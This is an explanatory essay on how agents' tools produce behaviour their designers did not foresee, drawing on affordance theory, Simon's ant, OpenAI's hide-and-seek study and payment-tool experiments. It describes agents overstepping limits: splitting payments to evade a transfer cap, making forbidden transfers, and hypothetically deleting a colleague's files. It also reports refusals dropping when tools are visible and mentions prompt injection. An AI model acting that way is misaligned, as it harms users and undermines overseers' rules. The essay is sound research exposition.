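# How the tools given to AI agents shape behaviour their designers did not foresee

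## AI agents, their tools and the idea of an affordance

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards completing a task. A language model on its own produces only text. Tools are functions that let it read or change things outside that text, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a payment function. The tools a developer connects therefore determine much of what the agent can do. Agents have often used tools in ways that the tools' builders had not planned. Some of these uses were harmless, a few were clever and others did damage.

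An explanation of an agent's behaviour has to consider the model and its environment together. The environment is everything the agent can perceive or affect, including its tools, files, networks, permissions, other agents and people. Two older ideas that help are Herbert Simon's claim that complex behaviour can come from a complex environment and the concept of an affordance, from the psychology of perception. An affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for an agent with particular abilities.

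### From language model to agent

The software around the model is the harness. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that writes and edits software on the user's computer.

Suppose a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. Before the model receives the request, the harness assembles a long text called the prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a definition of every tool, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. The request comes last. Most items carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority),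 which indicates how much weight the model should give them.

The model then responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell with a command that prints the README. The call is only a written request, and nothing happens on the computer until the harness runs the command. The harness then adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With the contents of the README now in the prompt, the model can write its next call, perhaps one that edits the file. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

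During a run, the model has only that growing text to work from, and the harness decides what goes into it. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter and continues from there. If a permission changes partway through, the harness adds a message about it to the end of the text.

The effects of an agent's run are in its environment, and they can differ from what the model writes about them. A 2026 Anthropic engineering article on testing agents describes a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome, however, is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

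Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the agent's actions from having any effect outside. Codex limits file and network access for the same purpose, but only for the shell tool that comes with it. Users can connect tools from other suppliers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox does not cover these tools, and each has to enforce its own restrictions.

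Writers do not yet agree on the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how the meanings of terms blur and people use the same term for different things. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for the harness, and Bolin sometimes uses "agent" for the harness without the model.

### Narrow tools and open-ended tools

A function that transfers money might take an account number and an amount and do one thing with them. Its designer can list nearly every possible effect of a call in advance. The function still isn't safe, since one wrong call may empty an account, but it can go wrong in only a few ways.

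A shell is a text interface for giving commands to a computer's operating system. The definition of the shell tool in Codex has a one-line description, which amounts to "runs a command and returns the output", and requires only one input, the command. With that input, an agent can call any program on the machine. It can use the same tool to copy a file, compile a program or contact a remote server. It can also combine commands, or write a new program and then run it. What an agent can do with a shell therefore depends on the installed software, the folders open to the agent, the state of the network and the commands the model has learned, none of which appears in the tool's definition.

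Many tools fall between the two. The money-transfer function, for example, might have a free-text field for a payment reference, which the designer added for invoice numbers. The function can then also carry messages, because whoever receives the money can read what the sender typed.

### Gibson's affordances

The psychologist James Gibson made up the noun "affordance" because he found no existing word that referred to both an environment and an animal. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether good or bad for the animal.

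His examples begin with the ground. A surface that is level, flat, large enough and rigid enough affords support. If it is also about knee-high, it affords sitting. But knee height differs between children and adults, and a surface that supports a water bug won't necessarily support a horse. Whether a bench is a seat therefore depends on the sitter's size as well as the bench's. William Warren later tested this with staircases. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) briefly describes the result. When people judged by eye which stairs they could climb, their answers came very close to what a calculation from step height and leg length predicts.

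One object has many affordances. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall. Gibson concluded that a person who knows what can be done with a thing may call it whatever they please. Naming a thing after one use does not remove the others, and the same is true of a tool whose designer has named it "payment" or "notes".

The postbox is the example that carries over best to software. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites posting only when the observer has a letter to send. Gibson argued instead that it affords letter-posting to anyone who can write a letter and lives where a postal service operates, even when they have nothing to post. Their needs affect only whether they notice this affordance.

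Critics have objected that a postbox is a poor fit for a theory about surfaces and light, since the shape of the slot doesn't show that a van will collect the letters at five o'clock. The example is useful here because the affordance depends on the box, on a person's ability to write letters and on a postal service. Similarly, a payment tool affords paying only if the model can write a valid tool call, a harness runs the call and a bank honours it. If any of these conditions fails, the affordance is gone, even if the tool's description hasn't changed.

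### Perceived affordances and signifiers

Donald Norman, an engineer who became a cognitive psychologist, brought the word into design in 1988 and narrowed its meaning. In *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008) he acknowledged that he had been referring to perceivable affordances, whereas Gibson's existed whether or not anyone knew about them. The narrower meaning suits designers, who care most about what users believe they can do, but it also led to confusion. Designers began to speak of "putting an affordance" on a screen when they drew a button there. Norman (1999) replied in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* that a user can already click on any point of the screen. The drawn button shows users an action they could already take, and it works only if they have learned the convention.

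Norman's eventual remedy was a separate word, "signifier", for any perceivable cue to what an agent can do or where to do it. A signifier may be deliberate, like the word "push" on a door, or accidental, like an empty platform that suggests the train has gone. *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the revised edition of his book, returns to a relational definition of affordance close to Gibson's and explicitly extends it to machines and robots. It also describes an accident of design that became a signifier. A wall built around a stairwell at a Korean university to stop people from falling happens to have a flat top. After somebody left an empty drink container on it, other people took this as a sign that empties could go there and added their own.

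For an AI agent, almost all signifiers are words, such as a tool's name, description and input names, a line in the instructions, a file's title, or a message from another agent. The user's request is also a signifier, since a request to pay a bill suggests that paying is possible.

Norman also distinguished physical constraints, which make an action impossible, as when a computer locks the mouse button, from cultural constraints, which are conventions that people can violate. Cutting an agent's network connection is a physical constraint, at least if the cut is complete. Writing "do not use the network" in the prompt adds a convention but leaves the affordance in place, so the agent can still do everything it could before. Both measures may work, but they fail in different ways.

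### Four combinations of possibility and information

Gaver distinguished whether an action is possible from whether any available information indicates it, two questions that the notion of a perceived affordance had conflated. A pit hidden by brush still affords falling, and a vertical door handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways, and each combination has a counterpart in the work of an agent like Codex.

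| Gaver's term | Is the action possible? | Does anything indicate it? | Example from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | The prompt contains a definition of the shell tool, and calls to the shell work. |
| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | The sandbox keeps the shell from writing outside the project folder, but a note-taking tool that the user connected can save files elsewhere. Nothing in the prompt mentions this. |
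| False affordance | No | Yes | The supplier of a connected tool withdraws it during a run. The definition stays in the prompt, and every call fails. |
| Correct rejection | No | No | The agent has no means of moving money, no text suggests one, and the agent does not try. |

These examples are invented, but the conditions for them exist. The hidden case follows from the limited reach of the Codex sandbox. For the false case, Bolin notes that suppliers can change their list of tools while an agent is running, and that updating the prompt in the middle of a long conversation prevents the system from reusing its earlier computation. The extra computation is a reason to design a harness that delays the update.

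Bolin's own sample list of tools includes one with unreliable signifiers, probably by mistake. The tool's name refers to a weather forecast, but its description refers to weather alerts for a US state, and it requires a latitude and longitude. The name signals a false affordance if the tool returns only alerts, and the description does if it returns only forecasts. A human programmer would try the tool anyway, and an agent may well do the same.

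Correct rejection is harder to establish than it appears in the table. If an agent has only a handful of narrow tools, a designer can check that none of them moves money. If the agent also has a shell, the designer has to rule out every program and network route that the shell can reach.

The cells can also change during a run. Gaver observed that acting on one affordance often reveals the next, and he called these sequential affordances. A door handle looks graspable, but a person learns that it turns only by grasping it. An agent loop produces sequential affordances at almost every step. For example, listing a folder reveals a script, reading the script reveals the address of a server, and contacting the server reveals what it accepts. A designer who reviews the tool list before the run sees only the first affordances in such a sequence, and by the fortieth call the agent may be acting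 on others several steps removed from them.

Gaver wrote about a single user facing a device. With AI agents, both the agent and the people who set it up may or may not perceive an affordance, and they have different information. A designer who thinks of a payment reference field as a place for invoice numbers does not see that it can also carry a message, though this may be obvious to a model trained on a lot of text about banking. Much of the behaviour that surprises designers probably starts with affordances that were perceptible to the agent but hidden from them.

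### Property or relation

Gibson left it unclear whether an affordance belongs to the environment or holds between the environment and the animal, and his followers took different sides. Michael Turvey and colleagues argued in 1981 that affordances are dispositional properties of things in the environment. A staircase is climbable even when nobody is climbing it, just as salt in a dry jar is soluble even though nothing is dissolving it. Climbing happens when the staircase meets an animal with the matching ability, which Turvey's group called an effectivity. Anthony Chemero holds that an affordance is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings, and a property of neither. Thomas Stoffregen, in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), also rejected the dispositional account, and argued that affordances belong to the animal and environment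 as a single system. Ecological psychologists "still argue a lot" about what affordances are and how they work, according to *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post on rereading the chapter.

The difference seldom matters for people, because their abilities change slowly. An AI agent's abilities can change overnight, when a developer replaces the model with a newer version and leaves the harness, tools and permissions unchanged. Suppose a folder the agent can access contains an old program in a rare programming language, which only the newer model can read. On Turvey's account, the program was modifiable all along, and the new model has supplied the missing effectivity. On Chemero's account, a new affordance now exists, although the environment has not changed.

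Affordances can be described as properties of the environment or as relations between the environment and a particular model. Both descriptions fit the facts, and both lead to the same practical advice, which is to re-examine the environment whenever the model changes. But someone who thinks of affordances as properties of the environment may list them once and keep relying on that list after the model changes. The relational account rules this out, because a list of affordances is always a list for a particular model. In Norman's example, a chair affords lifting to a person who can lift it but not to a weaker person who can't. The distinction matters to auditors of AI systems, who have adopted the word "affordance" for what a system can do in a given setting.

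### What carries over to language models

Gibson had a theory of what affordances are and a further theory that animals perceive them directly. In his account, the structure of the light reaching the eye specifies the ground as something to stand on, and the animal picks this up without inference and without first identifying the object. When the structure is misleading, the animal misperceives the affordance, as when a person walks into a closed glass door.

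A language model learns about a tool by reading its definition, not by perceiving the tool directly. Somebody wrote that definition in words that are linked to the tool only by convention, and the tool would behave the same way if the words were wrong. Gibson distinguished direct perception from knowledge gained through descriptions. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) draws on this distinction and stresses his view that descriptions don't let us test them against reality. Before its first tool call, an agent knows its tools only through descriptions.

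An agent can partly test a tool's description by calling the tool and reading the result. But the result is also text produced by software, and an error message can be as mistaken as a description. Some agents work from pictures of a screen, which brings them a little closer to perceiving the tool directly, though Norman insisted that buttons and menus are conventions too. For Gibson, perceiving the world always involved perceiving oneself, so a person sees a seat in relation to their own legs. A model has no body to perceive in this way and has to estimate its abilities from its training and the prompt, either of which may be out of date.

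*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) states that environments offer agents, "human or AI", possibilities for action that are directly perceivable. This claim is too strong for agents that work through text. Norman never accepted direct perception even for people, and he argued with Gibson for years that the brain must process what the senses deliver. He still kept the concept of an affordance, which suggests that the concept does not depend on the theory of direct perception.

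Wells (2002), in *Gibson's affordances and Turing's theory of computation*, applied the idea of an affordance to computation well before there were language models. He identified affordances with the configurations of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A configuration pairs the machine's internal state with the symbol it is reading, and together these determine the next step. This is about the simplest possible relation between an agent and its surroundings, and it does not depend on eyes or light.

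*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives a definition that engineers can use. It defines an affordance as a set of pairs, each combining a situation an agent might be in with an action it might attempt, where the action is likely to achieve its intended result. The action "pick up block" belongs in the set when paired with a situation where the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room, because the gripper would close on air. The definition does not include how the robot finds out whether an action will work. It differs from Gibson's only in making success depend on an intended result, but that result is fixed by the action (picking up is for getting hold of the block) and does not vary with what the robot needs.

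A tool call fits this form. "Pay 40 euros to this account" is an available action if and only if the harness has a working payment function and the model can fill in its inputs. In the sense that still applies to language models, an affordance is an action that is possible for this agent in this environment, whatever the text in front of it indicates.

### Unanticipated behaviour

Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers neither specified nor predicted. It can be useful, as when an agent finds a quicker way to build a program, or harmful, as when an agent deletes a colleague's files.

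Unanticipated behaviour differs from error because it can fully succeed at the task. An agent that misreads a digit and pays the wrong account has failed to do what its designers wanted, but any of them could have predicted this failure, and a sensible designer will have added a confirmation step.

An agent disobeys when it breaks an instruction. Designers often expect this and test how often it happens, so a broken rule may surprise no one. An agent can also do something unforeseen without breaking any rule, because nobody writes rules against actions they have not thought of.

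When an outsider attacks an agent, the attacker plans the agent's behaviour. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker might place text on a web page, hoping that a visiting agent will treat it as an instruction. The agent's designers may not have foreseen the result, but the attacker did, so the explanation depends on the attacker's intentions.

The categories can overlap, so it is better to ask whether each one applies than to assign an incident to only one. Suppose a company asks an agent to tell a supplier that a delivery will be late, and the agent has a payment tool but no email account. It sends the supplier one cent, with the news in the payment reference. The message arrives, so there is no error in the ordinary sense. The agent has broken no instruction, and no outsider planned this. The payment tool had this affordance from the day it was connected, but the people who connected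 it had not noticed.

It is hard to say who counts as a designer. The tools in a single Codex session can come from the makers of Codex, from the OpenAI service that runs the model and from suppliers the user chose, and other people trained the model. The author of a payment function may know that its reference field carries messages, while the person who connects it to an agent has never thought about it. Almost any incident also looks foreseeable once somebody has described it. The best evidence of what designers anticipated is what they wrote down beforehand, in a specification, a list of risks or a set of tests, but there may be few such records for many deployed agents.

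## Simon's ant and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence research, used the example of an ant to give a reason for looking first at an agent's surroundings when it does something unforeseen. People tend to look for the explanation inside the model instead. Fifty years after Simon published his example, OpenAI ran an experiment with simulated hide-and-seek players whose behaviour fits his claim well in some respects and badly in others.

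### The argument about the ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Simon (1996) describes an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops briefly to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is a series of irregular segments with a general direction. Simon imagines showing the unlabelled drawing to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat sailing between islands.

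Simon argues that the ant's path is complicated but the ant is simple, since it knows only roughly where home lies and deals with obstacles as it meets them. He concludes that the path's complexity comes from the beach.

The drawing shows a complicated path, but Simon's hypothesis was that the ant is simple "viewed as a behaving system", even though its cells and nerves are not. Suppose an engineer builds a machine with the size, legs and senses of an ant and gives it a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round anything it cannot climb. If the machine leaves the same kind of track on this beach and on similar ones, the rules are enough to explain the track, whatever goes on in the ant's cells. Simon thought engineers could already build such a machine, apart from making the parts small enough. He mentioned Grey Walter's electromechanical "turtle", which explored a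 room by touch and returned to its nest to recharge its batteries.

### People, and memory as part of the environment

Simon wrote that human beings, too, are quite simple as behaving systems, and that the apparent complexity of their behaviour comes largely from their environment. He qualified this by limiting his discussion to thinking, although he believed the claim held for the whole person. He also qualified it by regarding a person's memory "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment".

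The claim depends heavily on this treatment of memory, since two people with different educations can behave very differently in the same room. If memory counts as part of the environment, only a small set of fixed limits belongs to the person. Simon estimated that people can hold about seven familiar items in short-term memory, or two after an interruption, and that they need about eight seconds to store a new item for good. He considered nearly everything else in thinking to be learned.

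Some of his evidence came from chess experiments by Adriaan de Groot and others. Players looked at a position for about five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, masters could replace its 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters were barely better than the weak players. Simon inferred that masters have learned to recognise many arrangements of pieces that occur in real games, and that they have no special gift for remembering pictures.

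The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) attacked the ant passage as an example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. His complaint has some force against Simon's treatment of memory. If everything a person has learned counts as environment, almost any difference in behaviour can be put down to the environment, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim. *Models of Environment* (2016) points out that the ant became a classic example for philosophers of the extended mind, who hold that thinking can take place partly in things outside the head, such as a notebook.

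Whether a language model's memory counts as part of the model or its environment matters in practice. The prompt and any files of notes are outside the model, where a developer can read and edit them. What the model learned in training is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these go with the model into every harness that uses it. A developer deciding what to change will do better to count the notes as environment and the parameters as part of the model, although Simon's treatment would make both environment.

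### The hide-and-seek experiment

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained simulated players in a game of hide-and-seek. The players ran on a small neural network with 1.6 million parameters, not a language model. The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

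One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with fixed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps, all in positions that varied from game to game. A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area lost 10 points.

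A player could only move, grab the closest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Players neither gained nor lost points for touching the boxes or ramps.

The teams trained by playing against each other, so every new strategy on one side gave the other side a new problem. Six strategies appeared, one after another.

| Strategy | Games played by then (approximate) |
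|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

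The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The counts also vary between runs. When Baker and colleagues timed their standard set-up, it reached the stage where hiders lock up the ramps after 132 million games and 34 hours.

### Why the players could surf

A locked ramp stays where it is, but a player can still climb it. The seekers learned to drag a box to the edge of the arena, where the hiders had left the ramps. A seeker then climbed a ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena to the hiders' fort.

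This would not work on a real floor. A person standing on a crate moves forward by pushing backwards on it with their feet. If they also hold on to the crate, the backward push on the crate cancels the equal forward push on the person, and the crate goes nowhere. In the simulator, the move action applied a force directly to the player, even off the ground, and the box received no opposite push. The grab action tied the player to the box, so a player that had grabbed the box beneath it could move itself and bring the box along.

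Each of these rules is reasonable by itself, and only their combination made surfing possible. Players need to grab boxes to move them, and there is little reason to check whether players are touching the floor if everyone expects them to stay on it.

Baker and colleagues had expected locking up the ramps to be the last stage. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, refers to strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Box surfing had been possible since the first game, though nothing in the rules indicated it.

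In a variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food pellets and the hiders had to protect them. During the preparation time, the seekers could not move by themselves, but the hiders could still move them. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

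The experiment supports Simon in that a simple goal and a general learning method led to elaborate behaviour, and the arena made a large difference. Baker and colleagues trained players in several simplified arenas. With walls, all six strategies appeared even when a single hider played a single seeker. Without walls, teams of one to three players got only as far as the fourth strategy. In one-against-one games without walls, only two strategies appeared, and in most of these set-ups the hiders ran away with boxes as moving shields instead of building forts.

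The beach does not change when the ant finds a way round its pebbles, but much of each team's environment was the other team, which was also learning. Seekers had no need to surf until the hiders had learned to move the ramps out of reach.

### Different creatures on one beach

Simon claimed only that another small creature with its home in the same place might well follow a path similar to the ant's. A gull with a nest there would fly over the pebbles, so they would not affect its path. Two creatures' paths are alike only if the creatures have similar abilities and goals, so the beach alone cannot explain the ant's path.

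The same is true of the arena. The physics that allowed surfing was there from the start, yet players that had trained on 200 million games did not surf. They had the same bodies, possible actions and game rules as the players that later did.

Changing the goal also changed the behaviour. OpenAI trained other agents in a similar arena, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved objects around without apparent direction, whereas the hide-and-seek players built shelters.

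Changing the training method also had a large effect. During training, a second network estimated how well each game was going, using information about the whole arena, including objects a player could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to what the player could see, the players learned to use ramps but got no further with the same amount of computing. They never discovered surfing, although the arena still allowed it.

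Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with language models. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) describes a small grid world in which twenty agents respond to a shared hazard, choose between a café and a library, and talk to nearby agents. By running this same scenario with different underlying models, researchers can see which tendencies belong to a particular model.

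### What training writes into an agent

An untrained network with a learning rule may be simple in Simon's sense, but a hide-and-seek player that has been through 380 million games is not. Training has shaped its parameters to reflect how boxes move, how ramps work and what opponents usually do.

The players' skills were also closely tied to that arena. Baker and colleagues gave trained players five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let them continue learning. On three tasks, they did slightly better than networks that started from scratch. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, much like building a fort, they reached the same final score but learned slightly more slowly. The researchers believe the players' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

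*From Simon's ant to machine learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recasts the parable with the computer as the ant and its training data as the beach. On this reading, a vast amount of human writing has shaped a language model before anyone connects it to a tool. Some of what the model does with the tool may come from that writing. A model that has read thousands of discussions of how programmers get round a broken installer may try the same tricks when an installer fails, even though neither the harness nor the tool contains any hint of them.

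Training also complicates the evidence from the simplified arenas, because a separate set of players was trained in each one, so the players differed as well as the surroundings. With a language model, developers can change the tools after training without changing its parameters. If the model's behaviour then changes by more than it varies between runs, the change of tools caused the difference for that model.

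### When the model and the tools interact

Even a clean experiment may not show how much of a behaviour came from the model and how much from the environment, because sometimes the question has no answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid is a fair way to measure his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not show how much of the wall is due to each man. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

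An invented example shows how the problem arises with agents. A company asks an agent to find out why a program has stopped working and to fix it if possible. The cause is a full disk. The company tries two models, A and B, each with two sets of tools. One set can only read files, and the other also includes a shell. The table shows in how many of 100 runs the agent deletes a colleague's files to make room.

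| | Can only read files | Can read files and use a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 40 |

Suppose the company starts with model A and no shell. Adding the shell changes nothing. Replacing model A with model B then leads to 40 bad runs, so the model seems responsible for all of them. If the company switches to model B first, that changes nothing, and adding the shell then seems responsible for all 40. Undoing either change brings the number back to zero, so each could equally be credited with the whole effect, and the two shares would add up to 200 per cent.

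The company could average over the two orders and assign 20 runs to each cause. But this accounting rule would give an equal split for any two causes that have no effect separately, however different they were.

Epidemiologists call this pattern "synergism". Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, quote a definition of it as the existence of cases in which "both risk factors are needed for the effect". They distinguish this causal interaction from statistical interaction, which is present when an equation fitted to data needs an extra term for the two factors together.

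Many scientists ask instead how much of the variation among cases goes with variation in each cause. This question has an answer, but Lewontin showed that the answer holds only for the population it came from. Suppose every agent at one firm has a shell and half run on model B. That firm will find that all the difference in rates is between models. A second firm, which uses only model B and gives half its agents a shell, will find that all the difference is between tool sets. Both findings are correct, but neither firm's finding applies to the other. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a trait in a single case, though one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population.

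Lewontin recommended studying the whole relation between causes and outcomes. For genes, this means recording how each genetic type turns out in each environment, which he called the norm of reaction. The table above is a very small norm of reaction for agents. He allowed one exception, for causes whose effects simply add, because each cause then has a definite contribution. This would be the case if the shell led to 10 more bad runs with either model, and model B led to 5 more with either tool set.

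Peter Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticised Lewontin's examples for not separating effects from measurable factors. In his view, this obscures how hard it is to trace an observed difference between plant varieties to the genetic or environmental factors behind it. The agent table leaves a similar gap. It shows that model B behaves differently from model A when it has a shell, but not which aspects of its size, training data or later training cause the difference.

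After an incident, investigators can still ask whether another model would have done the same thing in that environment, and whether the same model would have done it with other tools. In the example, both answers are no, so the company can prevent the deletions by changing either the model or the tools. Box surfing was probably similar, because it did not appear when the researchers removed the walls or when they restricted the network that guided training.

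### How quickly combinations grow

The hide-and-seek players had three actions and two kinds of movable object, and their designers still missed a combination. AI agents usually have more to combine. A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of tools from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

The number of possible sequences grows much faster. If an agent with ten tools makes 20 calls, each to any tool, there are 10²⁰ sequences. An eleventh tool raises this to 11²⁰, about 6.7 times as many. Over 200 calls, the same extra tool multiplies the number by about 190 million. These figures leave out the inputs to each call, and a shell accepts any command as input.

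Such numbers are a poor guide to what an agent will try. Simon illustrated why with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each of the ten letters stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find digits that make the sum correct. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. The solver is told that D is 5. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0, which rules out every assignment with another value for T. A solver who keeps reasoning this way, letter by letter, and abandons each branch at the first contradiction has to examine only 68 branches.

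A better strategy removes nearly all the trial and error. In one column, O plus E plus any carried 1 must give a number ending in O, so E is either 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9.

An agent's search is selective as well. Most sequences of tool calls are pointless. Many fail because one tool's output can't be used as another's input, and many differ only in order, as when an agent reads the same two files in reverse. The model also chooses each call in response to the task and the last result, and its training makes some next steps far more likely than others.

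Even the few sequences an agent tries may include one that its designers never considered. The hide-and-seek players started with no knowledge of boxes and needed hundreds of millions of games to discover surfing. A language model already has extensive knowledge of software, so it may find an equally unexpected combination on its first attempt.

Designers cannot check 10²⁰ sequences, but they can check smaller combinations. Adding an eleventh tool creates ten new pairs, and a designer can ask what each makes possible. It also creates 45 new groups of three. A designer who checked only the pairs could easily miss something like box surfing, which required a ramp to get onto the box, a grip on the box and a move action that worked off the ground.

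## The same payment request with and without a payment tool

In March 2026, Yu, Carroll and Bentley reported an experiment that compared two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, with and without a payment tool. They concluded that access to the tool was a primary cause of the models' unsafe behaviour. Their data support a weaker claim, and later experiments with better controls have found effects ranging from a few percentage points to very large.

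### A simulated bank with a $1,000 limit

The models worked in a simulated bank. The prompt limited transfers to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. In the text-only condition, a model could only reply in words. In the agent condition, it received the same request and rules but could also call a function that transferred money. Because the rules were precise, a program could check every transfer against them.

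Yu and colleagues report 1,500 runs using five kinds of prompt. Some prompts were plain requests, while others added difficulties such as ambiguity or complexity. In one version of the agent condition, the bank blocked transfers that broke a rule, and in the other it let them through. The researchers could therefore distinguish forbidden actions that an agent tried (attempted violations) from those that took effect (realised violations).

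Without the payment tool, neither Llama nor Mistral made a forbidden transfer. With it, Llama's violation rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on the kind of prompt, and Mistral's ranged from 0% to 76%.

With complex prompts, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs but completed one in only 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails that stopped the model, and warn that a system may look safe only because something outside the model is blocking it. The warning is sound, but the 41% figure may reflect the design of the experiment. It is exactly half of 82%, the ratio any model would produce if the results pooled equal numbers of runs from a bank that blocks every violation and a bank that blocks none. The attempt rate is more informative about the model.

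In one case, a model was asked to transfer $2,000. It refused in the text-only condition but split the payment in two when it had the tool. Nobody had suggested this, and Yu and colleagues describe such behaviour as spontaneous. They had anticipated it, however, since they had written a rule against it. The transfer function allowed splitting from the start because an agent could call it twice.

### How much of the contrast holds by definition

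A model without a transfer function cannot transfer money, so any model would have scored 0% in the text-only condition. The rise from 0% to 85% therefore does not show that the tool made Llama more willing to break the rules.

The models' written answers are a fairer baseline, because a model can recommend a forbidden transfer in words. Yu and colleagues are inconsistent about these answers. They report perfect compliance in text in the abstract, but their results show up to 18% violations for Mistral in speech, a category that covers unsafe advice.

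The remaining comparison is between what a model endorses in words and what it attempts with the tool. Mistral's rate was at most 18% for endorsement and as high as 76% for attempts, though neither figure was fixed in advance. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, since judging advice is different from checking the amount of a transfer, but the gap is so wide that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

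The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size. If 1,500 runs were split evenly across two models, five kinds of prompt and three conditions, each combination would have 50 runs, and a rate of 82% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. But 50 runs can produce only even-numbered percentages, so the reported 85% and 41% must come from groups of a different size. A margin of error this large would not explain the gap between 18% and 76%, but it could easily change how the kinds of prompt compare.

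A comparison within the agent condition also remains valid. Mistral had the same transfer function throughout, yet it followed the rules when the request was plain and often broke them when it was ambiguous or complex. Llama broke them even with plain requests. The tool was therefore necessary for a forbidden transfer but not sufficient, and its effect depended on the model and the prompt. When causes interact in this way, Lewontin thought it meaningless to ask how much each contributed.

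The experiment is also narrow in scope. It covers one domain and uses Mistral 7B, a small model from a family that first appeared in 2023, and Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024.

### Seeing a tool and using it

A tool can affect a model by making an action possible and by adding its definition to the text the model reads. Yu and colleagues could not separate these effects, because they had no condition in which a model could see the tools but had to answer in prose. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* and add that condition. They tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs each request with suitable tools. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

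| Model | Text only | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Telling a model to behave as an agent made little consistent difference. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models and accounted for between 23% and 62% of the total drop. However, the scoring method changed at the same step. An AI judge rated the answers in the first two conditions, while a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the other two. A model therefore counted as failing to refuse in the third condition only if it made a harmful call after being told to answer in prose.

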